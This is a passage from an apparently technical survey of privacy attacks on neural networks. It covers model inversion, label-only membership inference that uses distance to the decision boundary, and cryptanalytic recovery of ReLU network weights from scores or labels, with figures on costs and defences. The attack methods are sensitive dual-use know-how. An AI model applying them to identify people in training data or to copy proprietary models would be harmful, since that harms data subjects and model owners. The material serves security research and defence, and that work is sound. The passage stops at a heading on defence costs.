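In July, the group expected the trade-off to apply only to defences meant to reduce information, and not to those that interfere with the gradients an attacker follows. Its regressions found no clear link with robustness for the second kind. In October 2026, the same three researchers revised that view in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They found that some defences of the second kind had looked private because the standard attack was failing.

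The new study covered five more defences. NegLS makes the network overconfident, Trap-MID plants a decoy pattern for the attacker to find, and MIDRE erases random parts of the training images. RoLSS removes a connection that lets gradients bypass some of the final layers, and a variant weakens that connection. The study also included AT-AT, two strengths of adversarial training, and MixUp, the common technique of training on blends of two images.

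The researchers raised PPA's learning rate tenfold and tried two replacements for its loss function. The first was the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the target label's raw score is p − 1, where p is the network's confidence in that label. This gradient approaches zero as p approaches 1, so the attack can stall on an overconfident network. The second loss gives the target label a weight of about 1.05 and every other label a slightly negative weight. Its gradient is about p − 1.05, which is still about −0.05 when the network is completely confident.

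They also scored the same images with a second Inception network that had gone through adversarial training, because an ordinary one may recognise a reconstruction by patterns that people can't see, or miss a likeness that they can. The table shows results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. "Strongest" is the highest score among standard PPA and the two modified versions, and the last column gives that maximum under the robust evaluator. The baseline figures differ from July's because some networks and the set of people attacked are different.

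| Training | Robust at 0.0025 | Robust at 0.0005 | Standard PPA | Strongest | Strongest, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.4% | 85.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| TL-DMI | 0% | 0% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| NegLS | 6.8% | 78.4% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| Trap-MID | 0% | 0% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| MixUp | 0% | 78.9% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial (stronger) | 84.8% | 87.7% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 96.0% |
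| AT-AT | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

NegLS had seemed to protect privacy with almost no loss of robustness, but most of that protection disappeared under the modified attacks. TL-DMI, one of the three defences in the July regression, also leaked about three times as much under them as under the standard attack. AT-AT was the only defence in the table whose leakage did not rise. The modifications helped IF-GMI much less. On the same dataset and architecture, they raised leakage for only three of the 13 types of training, though one of these was NegLS, where it rose from 8.7% to 53.2%.

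The choice of evaluator can reverse a comparison. Under the strongest attacks, the ordinary evaluator recognised fewer people in reconstructions from the adversarially trained network than in those from the undefended one (63.2% against 96.9%), while the robust evaluator recognised more (96.0% against 76.4%). A third measure, the distance between reconstructions and real photographs according to the face-recognition network FaceNet, also showed more leakage from the undefended network, in line with the ordinary evaluator. The researchers treat neither Inception network as ground truth. A robust evaluator may be better at recognising faces from robust networks, which would strengthen the apparent link between robustness and leakage. They report no test of whether people can recognise the reconstructions.

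They then fitted the July regression to 16 networks that were undefended or used MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, and used it to predict leakage for 32 networks with other kinds of training. They left out AT-AT because its purpose is to lower robustness. The typical prediction error was 28 percentage points with the standard attack and evaluator. With the modified attacks and the robust evaluator, it was 16 points, and the correlation between predicted and measured leakage was stronger. This is better evidence than the July fit because none of the 32 networks were used to fit the regression. The result also extends the trade-off to a second family of architectures.

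But the relationship is weaker than July's figures implied, and some coefficients changed sign. In July, higher robust accuracy at 0.00001 was associated with more leakage when the other predictors were held fixed, but in all four October regressions it was associated with less. Such changes are common when predictors are closely correlated and the sample is small, and they make it unsafe to interpret any one coefficient as the amount of robustness lost by protecting privacy.

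Differences in robustness don't fully explain differences in leakage. TL-DMI and Trap-MID both had 0% robust accuracy at the two larger perturbation sizes in the table, and 83.6% and 85.6% respectively at 0.00001. Their ordinary accuracies were also similar, at 89.1% and 92.6%. But under the strongest attack, Trap-MID leaked nearly twice as much as TL-DMI, whichever Inception network was used for scoring.

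## Detecting training records by their distance from the decision boundary

Most of the membership inference attacks described so far use the network's confidence scores, but two groups working at the same time found that returning only labels is not enough to stop membership inference. Training records tend to be farther from the decision boundary than other records, and attacks that search for adversarial examples also measure that distance. An attacker who can estimate pointwise robustness can therefore test for membership without seeing any scores.

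### Why distance can replace confidence

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, start from logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a confidence between 0 and 1. If p is the confidence in the predicted label and ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, the straight-line distance to the boundary is

log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

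In the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and b = −5, the input (1, 1) has a score of 2, a confidence of 88% and a distance of 2/5 = 0.4 from the decision boundary. The input (2, 1) has a score of 5, a confidence of 99.3% and a distance of 1. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every input, ranking records by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence.

Neural networks have no such formula, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to hold roughly, because networks behave almost linearly close to the data. Their rule is to call a record x with correct label y a member if

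dist(x, y) > τ

The distance counts as zero if the network mislabels x. The attacker chooses the threshold τ by trying the rule on a shadow model. With τ = 0, the rule becomes the simplest attack from the 2019 experiments, in which the attacker guesses "member" whenever the network labels x correctly.

They estimated the distance in three ways:

- **With the weights.** The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to search for the closest input with a different label. This served as a white-box benchmark.
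- **With labels only.** An attack called HopSkipJump starts from any input that the network labels differently and moves towards x until it reaches the boundary. It then queries nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faces, moves to a boundary point closer to x, and repeats.
- **With random noise.** The attacker adds noise to x many times and counts how often the label stays correct.

### Results without scores

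The table shows the accuracy of three attacks on networks in Choquette-Choo and colleagues' experiments. The label-only attack used HopSkipJump for the image datasets and random noise for the others.

| Data (training records) | Correct label means "member" | Confidence scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs (30,000) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST digits (1,000) | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
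| Purchase, shopping records (10,000) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Texas, hospital records (10,000) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Location, places visited (1,600) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult, census records (10,000) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The label-only attack was never more than four points behind the score-based one. The first column shows how badly some of these networks overfit. The simplest attack's 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 means that the network was 67 points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. Measuring distance improved on that attack's accuracy by only 4.5 points.

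*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) assumes a weaker attacker, who has no data resembling the training set and cannot train a shadow model. This attacker sets the threshold by measuring the distances of random-noise images, which are certain not to be in the training set. Li and Zhang attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and the faces of 19 people, using up to 15,000 queries per image. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on only 100 images, the average distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. Networks trained on 1,000 or more images were less exposed, but the attack still worked.

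Both groups also tested MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the scores without changing the predicted label. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests on MNIST and the four non-image datasets, it reduced the score-based attack's accuracy to 50%, which is chance, but had no effect on the label-only attack. Li and Zhang measured the AUC, which is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. On one CIFAR-10 network, MemGuard reduced the AUC of a score-based attack from 0.87 to 0.52, but the boundary attack's AUC stayed at 0.87.

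MemGuard had looked effective because its developers tested it with attacks tuned on undefended networks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call what defences like MemGuard do confidence masking, and suggest detecting it by comparing a score-based attack with the simplest label attack. Anyone who sees scores also sees labels, so if the score-based attack does much worse, the defence has probably hidden membership information without removing it.

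### Certified radii as a membership signal

Li and Zhang also compared certified radii for members and non-members. They obtained the radii by randomised smoothing, the method that Jin and colleagues use for Robust Privacy. The smoothed version of a network returns the label that the network gives most often when normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. If the correct label has probability p₁ under this noise and the likeliest other label has probability p₂, the certified radius is

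R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. If p₁ rises to 0.99 and p₂ falls to 0.01, the radius grows to 0.58.

The average radius was larger for members than for non-members in 23 of 24 comparisons, which covered four datasets at six training-set sizes each. The exception was a face network (0.0571 for members and 0.0607 for non-members). Some of the other differences were tiny, such as 0.1036 against 0.1032 on CIFAR-10. The largest difference on that dataset was 0.1814 against 0.0909.

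These averages are weak evidence about individual records. Li and Zhang did not use the radii to classify records as members or non-members, and the radius is defined only for correctly labelled images. If mislabelled images count as zero, a network that mislabels more test images than training images will show a smaller average for non-members, even if the correctly labelled images in both groups are equally robust. Judging by the AUC of the simplest attack, the network with the largest difference was about 63 points less accurate on new images than on training images, so the accuracy gap alone could explain its result.

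The noise attack, which uses the share of noisy copies that keep the correct label (p₁ in the radius formula), provides better evidence. On the shopping records, it was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the simplest attack. A service that returned an exact smoothing radius for any submitted record would therefore reveal nearly the same statistic in one answer. The leak might be larger or smaller in practice, since developers who want large certificates usually train on noisy inputs, and the attack on the shopping records flipped yes-or-no entries instead of adding Gaussian noise. Publishing radii for a public test set would be much safer, because everyone already knows those records were not used for training.

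### Explanations that reveal the distance

Some commercial services return an explanation with each label, and these explanations can also reveal a record's distance from the decision boundary. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which show a customer a changed version of their record that would have received a different label. For example, a rejected loan applicant might see the same application with a higher income. The attacker measures how far the changed record is from the original.

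One explanation method, Growing Spheres, samples points at increasing distances from the record until one gets a different label. With its explanations, the attack was 95.0% accurate on the shopping records, 82.0% on the hospital records and 80.2% on the location records, using one query per person. On the census data it was 49.2% accurate, no better than guessing, because that network had almost no gap between training and test accuracy. The attacker needs about 30 records whose membership is already known, to set the threshold and to find out which side of it the members are on. Hamdache and colleagues found that non-members are sometimes farther from the boundary.

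Failure to find a counterfactual explanation can also be evidence that a record was in the training set. On the hospital records, Growing Spheres found a valid counterfactual for 95.9% of non-members but only 78.4% of members, probably because members were more often too far from the boundary for its limited search to reach.

A verifier's counterexample has the same form as a counterfactual explanation, so it could leak membership in the same way if the verifier searches for one close to the original input. Hamdache and colleagues did not test verifiers or robustness certificates. They also report only average accuracy and AUC, which do not show how many people an attacker could identify with few false positives.

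### Records that are merely easy to classify

A single distance threshold, like a single confidence threshold, flags many easy non-members and misses unusual members. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) found that when HopSkipJump flagged the 4.4% of CIFAR-10 images with the largest distances, 39% of them were non-members, compared with 50% of all the images tested. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem.

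*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) reports two other weaknesses in the 2020 attacks. HopSkipJump starts from a random image, and when Xu ran it ten times on the same 200 images, the distance it measured was stable for only about half of them. Much of the attacks' apparent success came from images the network misclassified, which the attacks automatically label as non-members. When Xu tested only correctly classified images, the AUC on the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.82 to 0.73.

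Xu's attack first searches towards every other class, gradually dropping those where the distance to the decision boundary shrinks slowly. It then measures the same distance for copies of the image shifted by one pixel, and subtracts their average from the distance for the original. This average is a rough estimate of how far the image would be from the boundary if it had not been in the training set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of members found from 0% to 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.2% to 0.6% on CIFAR-100.

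Those gains are small and uncertain. The CIFAR-10 test had 500 members and 500 non-members, so 1.4% is seven images, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows no mistakes. The method also assumes that the network did not train on the shifted copies, but many developers train on shifted images to improve accuracy.

### One query per record

OSLO (one-shot label-only) chooses a separate perturbation for each record. The attacker trains several surrogate networks on similar data that excludes the record, then uses some of them to build an adversarial example, gradually increasing the perturbation. The attacker uses the other surrogates to estimate how much perturbation would fool a network that did not train on the record. Once their confidence in the correct label falls below a chosen level, the attacker stops and sends the altered image to the target network. If the target still labels it correctly,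 the attacker concludes that the target trained on the original image.

On a CIFAR-100 network, OSLO found 6.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the best older label-only attack found 0.3%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, OSLO found 18.9% and the older attack found 2.7%. OSLO depends on matching the perturbation to each record. When Peng and colleagues instead gave every CIFAR-10 image the same limit of 16/255 per pixel, the attack flagged 2.3% of members and 1.4% of non-members.

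Peng and colleagues emphasise precision, the share of flagged records that are members. OSLO's precision reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10, in a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. At that setting OSLO found 5% of the members, so its precision corresponds to flagging 50 members and two non-members. As with LiRA, precision falls when members are rare, a situation that *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes as common in practice. With 1,000 members in a million people, the same error rates would give OSLO a precision of 2.4%.

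*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DHAttack, which also sets a separate baseline for each record. The attacker blends the image step by step with a white one and notes when the target model's label changes. This gives the distance to the decision boundary in one fixed direction, which takes far fewer queries to measure than the shortest distance. The attacker repeats the measurement on 256 shadow models that did not train on the image and checks whether the target's distance is unusually large by comparison.

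With 30 to 50 queries per image, DHAttack found 1.6% to 2.9% of the members of three CIFAR-10 networks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The older attacks in the comparison found at most 0.34%, and one of them, the single-query method *You Only Query Once*, found at most 0.18%. But DHAttack barely improved the average AUC, and it was much weaker when the target did not overfit badly. On two traffic-sign networks with accuracy gaps of 7 and 8 points, it found 0.16% and 0.68% of members.

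Returning only labels may therefore still give some protection against the most reliable identifications. LiRA, which uses scores, identified 34.2% of the training records of an ordinary CIFAR-100 network at the same false-positive rate. This is about five times OSLO's share, although the networks and the attackers' resources were different.

*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes that attackers who have confidence scores concentrate on records close to the boundary. A network that was not trained on such a record is unlikely to be confident about it, so unexpected confidence is more likely to come from memorisation. This is compatible with the 2020 finding that members are farther from the boundary on average, because an easy record, which is far from the boundary for every network, reveals little about which one trained on it.

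### Limiting queries

In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' experiments, HopSkipJump needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the white-box benchmark, which would have cost about 25 cents at one commercial service's prices. They doubt that limiting queries would help much, because an attacker can open several accounts. Li and Zhang's attack needed only 131 queries to reach an AUC of 0.82 on their most overfitted CIFAR-10 network.

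A provider might still notice thousands of nearly identical inputs, and the newer attacks avoid this by doing most of the work with other models or data. OSLO's single query depends on surrogates trained on 25,000 images from the same source as the target's data. DHAttack first uses the target to label 20,000 images, though it works almost as well without this step. *LoMime* (2026) trains a copy on the target's answers, then tests for membership on the copy with no further queries. According to Hamdache and colleagues, LoMime's AUC on the shopping records was about 0.57 with 10,000 queries and 0.87 with a million. Because the same copy can be used to test every record, LoMime is most useful to someone who wants to check many people.

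### Defences that reduced the leak

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differentially private training and strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, consistently reduced membership leakage. Both also protected unusual records, which were otherwise easier to identify, but made the networks considerably less accurate. Li and Zhang likewise found that strong regularisation or privacy noise made their attacks less successful but significantly reduced accuracy.

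Training on altered copies of the images was a less reliable defence. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on copies shifted by up to five pixels, its test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the ordinary distance attack became less accurate. But an attack that checked the labels of shifted copies became more accurate, because the network had learned to recognise those copies too. Adversarial training weakened OSLO somewhat, though Peng and colleagues do not consider it a sufficient defence. Examples built on ordinary surrogates may fail to fool a robust network, so this result doesn't contradict the experiments in which adversarial training increased leakage.

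Li and colleagues measured how much DP-SGD reduces accuracy when used as a defense against DHAttack. The table shows their results for one CIFAR-10 network, including the share of members the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Random guessing would find 0.1% of members.

| Training | Test accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 1.56% |
| Clipping without noise | 57.5% | 0.83% |
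| DP-SGD, ε = 1,523 | 58.1% | 0.20% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 43 | 48.2% | 0.09% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6 | 37.7% | 0.12% |

Clipping alone reduced accuracy by 18 points. Adding a little noise then removed most of the remaining leakage without reducing accuracy further. At ε = 1,523 the formal guarantee is meaningless, so this protection has been shown only against the attacks the researchers tried. A stronger guarantee made the network much less accurate but had almost no effect on DHAttack's success, which was already close to chance.

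Starting from a network trained on other data can recover much of the accuracy lost to differentially private training. Choquette-Choo and colleagues adapted a network trained on CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. When they retrained only the last layer, their attacks did no better than the simplest one. Combining this kind of transfer with differentially private training gave the best balance of accuracy and privacy of the defences they tested.

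## Recovering a network's weights from its answers

A label-only membership attack locates points on the decision boundary and estimates which way the boundary faces there. These measurements also reveal information about the model itself. In the earlier linear example, three exact distances were enough to recover the classifier. Recovering a neural network takes many more measurements, and the number depends on whether the attacker wants a copy that behaves similarly or the weights themselves.

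### Copies that behave similarly

An attacker who mainly wants to fool the model can use a rough copy, called a substitute model. The attacker sends the target a batch of inputs, records the labels, and trains the substitute to give the same labels. To improve it, the attacker shifts some inputs in the direction that most changes the substitute's answer, gets the target's labels for the shifted inputs, and trains again. This concentrates the queries near the substitute's decision boundary, where the two models are most likely to disagree.

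The attacker has the substitute's weights and can run projected gradient descent on it to build adversarial examples. These often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one network also fools others trained for the same task, so the attacker sends them to the target. The attack can work even if the substitute is wrong about many inputs, as long as enough of the adversarial examples transfer.

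A rival who wants to sell the same service needs a copy that does the task well, but it doesn't have to match the target on every input. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of copy from a functionally equivalent one, which reproduces the target's outputs on all inputs. If the target misreads a smudged 7 as a 1, the rival's copy may read it correctly, but a functionally equivalent copy must also read it as a 1. Training a network on the target's answers rarely produces a functionally equivalent copy, so researchers who want one try to work out the target's weights.

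Even a perfect attack can't determine the order of the neurons within a layer or the scale of each neuron's weights. Doubling all the weights and the constant term that feed into a ReLU doubles its output, and halving the weights on its outgoing connections cancels the change. "Exact" recovery therefore means finding the weights up to reordering and rescaling. This still leaves nearly all the unknown numbers to find. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that rescaling removes only one unknown per neuron, and that networks usually have far more weights than neurons.

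### Creases in a piecewise linear function

Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the scores have a constant slope, and the slope changes at the boundary between two regions. Exact extraction methods search for these boundaries because each one shows where a particular neuron switches on or off.

Take a network with two inputs and the score

2·max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) + max(0, x₁)

When x₁ is positive and 3x₁ + 4x₂ is below 5, only the second neuron is on, and the slope of the score is (1, 0). When 3x₁ + 4x₂ rises above 5, the first neuron switches on and the slope becomes (7, 8). The difference is (6, 8), which points in the same direction as the first neuron's weights, (3, 4). Any point on the crease, such as (1, 0.5), fixes the constant term. The attacker can't tell whether the neuron has weights (3, 4) and an outgoing weight of 2, or weights (6, 8) and an outgoing weight of 1, but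 both versions give identical scores.

The crease does not show on which side the neuron is active. If u stands for 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, then 2·max(0, u) and 2·max(0, −u) have the same crease, because they differ by 2u, which has no crease. Researchers therefore first recover a neuron's signature, its list of weights up to an unknown multiple, and then its sign, which identifies the active side. Guessing the signs for a layer of 256 neurons would mean trying up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

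In the input space, a deeper layer's creases bend wherever they cross a crease from an earlier layer. But an attacker who has recovered the first layer can compute its outputs for any input, and the second layer's creases are flat in terms of those outputs. The attack therefore works through the network layer by layer, and an error in recovering one layer affects all the later ones.

Most of this work has appeared at cryptography conferences. Recovering a network's weights from chosen queries resembles recovering a block cipher's key, because both systems alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones. A ReLU network is easier to attack in one respect, because a tiny change to its input almost always changes its output proportionally, whereas a cipher is designed so that a tiny change scrambles the output.

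### Extraction from full scores

The early attacks assumed that the attacker sees the network's raw scores at full precision. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters (weights and constant terms), using roughly three million queries and less than an hour of computation. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026), their method was about a million times as accurate as the previous one and used a hundredth of the queries. But the network had only one hidden layer, and the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

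In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to recover signs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. They nudge the input on each side of a crease. The scores tend to change more on the side where the neuron is active, because there it passes the change on to later layers, while on the other side its ReLU blocks it. They reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

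That experiment started from signatures that the researchers assumed an attacker already had. When Foerster and colleagues ran both steps together, they could not get past the third layer, and they found that signature recovery was the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues then identified two causes. First, in deep networks, the creases an attacker finds may not contain enough information to determine all of a neuron's weights, and the older method returned wrong weights instead of reporting the problem. Second, the older method could mistake a crease from a deeper layer for one from the layer under attack.

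After correcting both problems, Liu and colleagues were the first to fully extract deep networks from their scores in polynomial time. Their targets had eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, for a total of 64 hidden neurons, compared with 2,048 in the 2024 experiment. The larger of these networks had about 25,000 parameters. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

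### Extraction from labels alone

The earlier attacks needed raw scores, and several of the researchers who developed them described returning only labels as a defence. In 2024, Chen and colleagues showed that labels alone can be enough, in principle, to recover the weights. Their method recovers a single-output ReLU network from its yes-or-no answers. They estimate that recovering a network with d₀ inputs, n hidden neurons and k hidden layers takes about d₀ · 2ⁿ queries, multiplied by a factor for the desired precision, and about n · 2^(n² + n + k) steps of computation.

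That is about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten neurons, which is far beyond any computer. The 2ⁿ in Chen and colleagues' estimate is exponential in the number of neurons, though later papers often describe this attack as needing only polynomially many queries. Chen and colleagues attacked networks with up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on one processor core. Those networks had at most four hidden neurons, so nearly all the parameters were connections to a very large number of inputs.

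In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024, presented at Eurocrypt 2025), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues claimed an attack that extracts a network from its labels alone in polynomial time and with polynomially many queries. An attacker who sees only labels can't see a crease directly, because the label is usually the same on both sides. But the decision boundary is also made of flat pieces, and it bends where it crosses a crease. The attacker follows the boundary until it bends, and so finds a point where some neuron switches.

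With two inputs, each bend is a single point. If the attacker finds bends at (1, 0.5) and (−1, 2) and knows that the same neuron caused both, the crease must be the line through them, 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. With three inputs, a bend is a line and the crease is a plane containing it. After one bend, the plane could still be at any angle around that line, and a second bend from the same neuron fixes it. The same reasoning works with thousands of inputs, but deeper layers take more bends because some of the previous layer's neurons are off at each one, and the attacker can't learn about their connections from that bend.

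To find the signs, Carlini and colleagues measured how far the decision boundary runs on each side of a bend before a neuron in a later layer makes it bend again. The inputs to later neurons change more when the target neuron is on, so those neurons tend to switch sooner and the flat piece on that side tends to be shorter. A rough calculation predicts that later neurons' values change about 1.4 times as fast on the active side, and the measured ratio was about 1.2. A single bend can give the wrong sign, so the attack takes a majority vote over many bends. If each bend gives the right sign only 55% of the time, the attack needs about 1,000 bends for 99% confidence.

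The method was tested on an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core computer, and the signs took another 8.5 hours. All the signs were correct, and most of the weights were accurate to 18 or more binary digits.

An outsider could not have repeated this experiment. For each layer, the researchers assumed that they had recovered the previous layers perfectly, and they computed the boundary's slope from the network's internals instead of estimating it through queries. They also left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they say would take weeks with a simple method. They call the result a proof of concept. The experiment is good evidence that the individual steps work on a network of that size, but it does not show that the errors stay manageable when an attacker performs all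 the steps in sequence.

### Neurons that almost never switch

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, October 2025) challenged the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. The attack must find bends for every neuron that matters, so it must find inputs on both sides of each such neuron's crease. Carlini and colleagues had treated neurons without usable bends as a rare exception in normally trained networks.

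Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then fed them random inputs. The lowest probability of any neuron in a layer being on fell exponentially with depth, and so did the lowest probability of any being off. They also searched for a million bends and found that a neuron's share of them was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is on. This is the chance that the neuron is on for one of two random inputs and off for the other. It is 0.5 for a neuron that is on half the time and about 0.000002 for one that is off for only one input in a million, so the second neuron's bends are 250,000 times rarer.

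A neuron that is always off contributes nothing to the output, so it doesn't hinder the attack. But one that is always on, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, contributes to every answer. They left one persistent neuron out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. The error fell at first as they collected more bends, then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the target's width.

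This is a serious objection to the polynomial-time claim, which describes how the work grows as networks get larger, because the number of queries here grows exponentially with depth. It does not refute the experiment on a network with four hidden layers, where such neurons may be absent or few. The evidence is also limited to random inputs and a small range of trained networks, so it does not prove that every deep network has persistent neurons or that a more careful search could not find their bends.

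Ito and colleagues also proposed cross-layer extraction to get round the problem. Suppose that a second-layer neuron computes max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ + 1), where h₁ and h₂ are outputs of first-layer ReLUs. Since h₁ and h₂ can't be negative, this neuron never switches off, so it has no crease and always outputs h₁ + 2h₂ + 1. If a third-layer neuron multiplies this output by 3, it receives 3h₁ + 6h₂ + 3, and the position of its crease depends on h₁ and h₂ in the ratio 1 to 2. The attacker finds the persistent neuron's weights, up to scale, by analysing the third-layer crease in terms of both the first layer's outputs and those of the other second-layer neurons.

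When a layer has several persistent neurons, the method recovers only combinations of their weights. The attacker can still build a working copy by leaving out those neurons' ReLUs and using the combinations in place of the original weights. In tests on layers with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons, the recovered combinations matched the true ones almost perfectly.

The copy is correct only while the neurons stay in their assumed states. If it fixes 20 neurons as on or off, and each leaves that state for at most one input in a million, the copy is guaranteed to be correct for at least 99.998% of inputs. That guarantee assumes that the attacker can locate bends without numerical error, which is why Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and the one they criticise as entirely theoretical.

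### A complete attack on small networks

In September 2026, the same three researchers reported a working attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). They recovered trained networks from the labels they output, without any access to the internals. Carlini's group had also added a complete black-box demonstration to an updated version of its paper, but on an artificial network whose weights were not learned from data. The group had adjusted that network so that each neuron was on for about half the inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

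The new attack finds signs without extra queries. A neuron's weights help determine the direction of the decision boundary only on the side where the neuron is active. The attacker compares the recovered signature with the boundary's direction on both sides of about 50 bends, and the side where the alignment varies more is usually the active one. In a test with error-free data from a network with five layers of 128 neurons, the method gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 neurons. Carlini's method got 337 right from the same bends, though it was designed to use many more.

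The complete attack also has to reject false signatures, which become common in deeper layers. Some weights are hard to recover because the two neurons they connect are rarely or never in the right states together. The attacker runs a targeted search for those weights and uses cross-layer extraction for any that the search can't find. None of the target networks had persistent neurons, so the attack has not been tested on the problem that Ito and colleagues raised in 2025.

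The table compares five of the experiments. The times for the 2026 attack exclude collecting the bends, the step that uses nearly all of its queries.

| Attack | Answers used | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Queries | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Scores | 128 in one layer | About 100,000 | 3 million | Under an hour |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | At most 4 | Up to 100,000 | Exponential in neurons | Several hours, one core |
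| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels, with help from the internals | 832 in four layers | 935,370 | Not measured | 24.5 hours, 256 cores |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 64 in four layers | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 96 in six layers | 14,090 | 106 billion | 47 to 66 minutes, without signs |

In the 2026 experiments, the attack recovered every neuron that was on for more than 1% of random inputs, and the copies gave the same label as the originals for 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figures don't measure agreement on real images of the digits and clothes the networks had learned to classify. The copies probably agree well on those too, because the recovered hidden-layer weights were accurate to about one part in 100,000.

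### How practical the threat is

Exact extraction from labels is possible but currently very expensive, even for very small networks. Anyone with an ordinary computer could train networks similar to the two in the 2026 experiment in minutes. Extracting those two would cost roughly $530,000 and $10.6 million at about a hundredth of a cent per query, the commercial price that Choquette-Choo's group used for its membership attacks. At 1,000 queries per second, the queries would take about two months for the smaller network and more than three years for the larger one.

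The complete attack is far from working on larger networks. The public image classifier that Xiaowei Huang's group verified in 2016 had 138 million parameters, nearly 10,000 times as many as the larger network in the 2026 experiment. The attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and every neuron is a ReLU connected to all the neurons in the previous layer. Most modern image and language models have a different structure, although researchers have extracted part of some commercial language models with another method.

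Attackers with other aims seldom need exact weights, since they can usually find an adversarial example or test whether a record was in the training data with a few thousand queries at most. Exact weights would help most with attacks that need white-box access, such as reconstructing faces by model inversion. If extraction became easy, a company that returns only labels would be as exposed to those attacks as one that publishes its weights.

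### The need for exact arithmetic

Many of these experiments depend on the target computing its answers with 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. The attacker estimates a slope by changing the input slightly and comparing two nearly equal answers, so rounding can greatly distort the estimate. If the scores are near 1 and the attacker changes an input by 0.001, rounding can change the estimated slope by only about 2 × 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers. The error can reach about 0.0001 with 32-bit numbers and about 1 with 16-bit numbers, which may be larger than the slope itself. A bigger change to the input reduces this error, but it may cross a crease and mix two slopes.

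Carlini and colleagues note that using more digits shrinks rounding errors exponentially and adds only modestly to computing time. An attacker can use more digits in their own calculations, but the owner decides how precisely the network computes its answers. Developers often run networks with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers because it is faster, and this also gives some protection.

That protection may weaken as the methods improve. Abad and colleagues tested signature recovery with all three kinds of number. Earlier attacks used one of the network's scores at a time, but when a neuron switches, the slopes of all the scores change in proportion to the same weights. Combining these changes averages out some rounding error without extra queries, and the improvement was clearest with 32-bit numbers. Two other refinements could make the estimates worse at low precision, because the attacker could no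 longer reliably tell whether two inputs were on the same side of a crease. Abad and colleagues also assumed that the attacker can see raw scores, which few services provide.

### What defences cost

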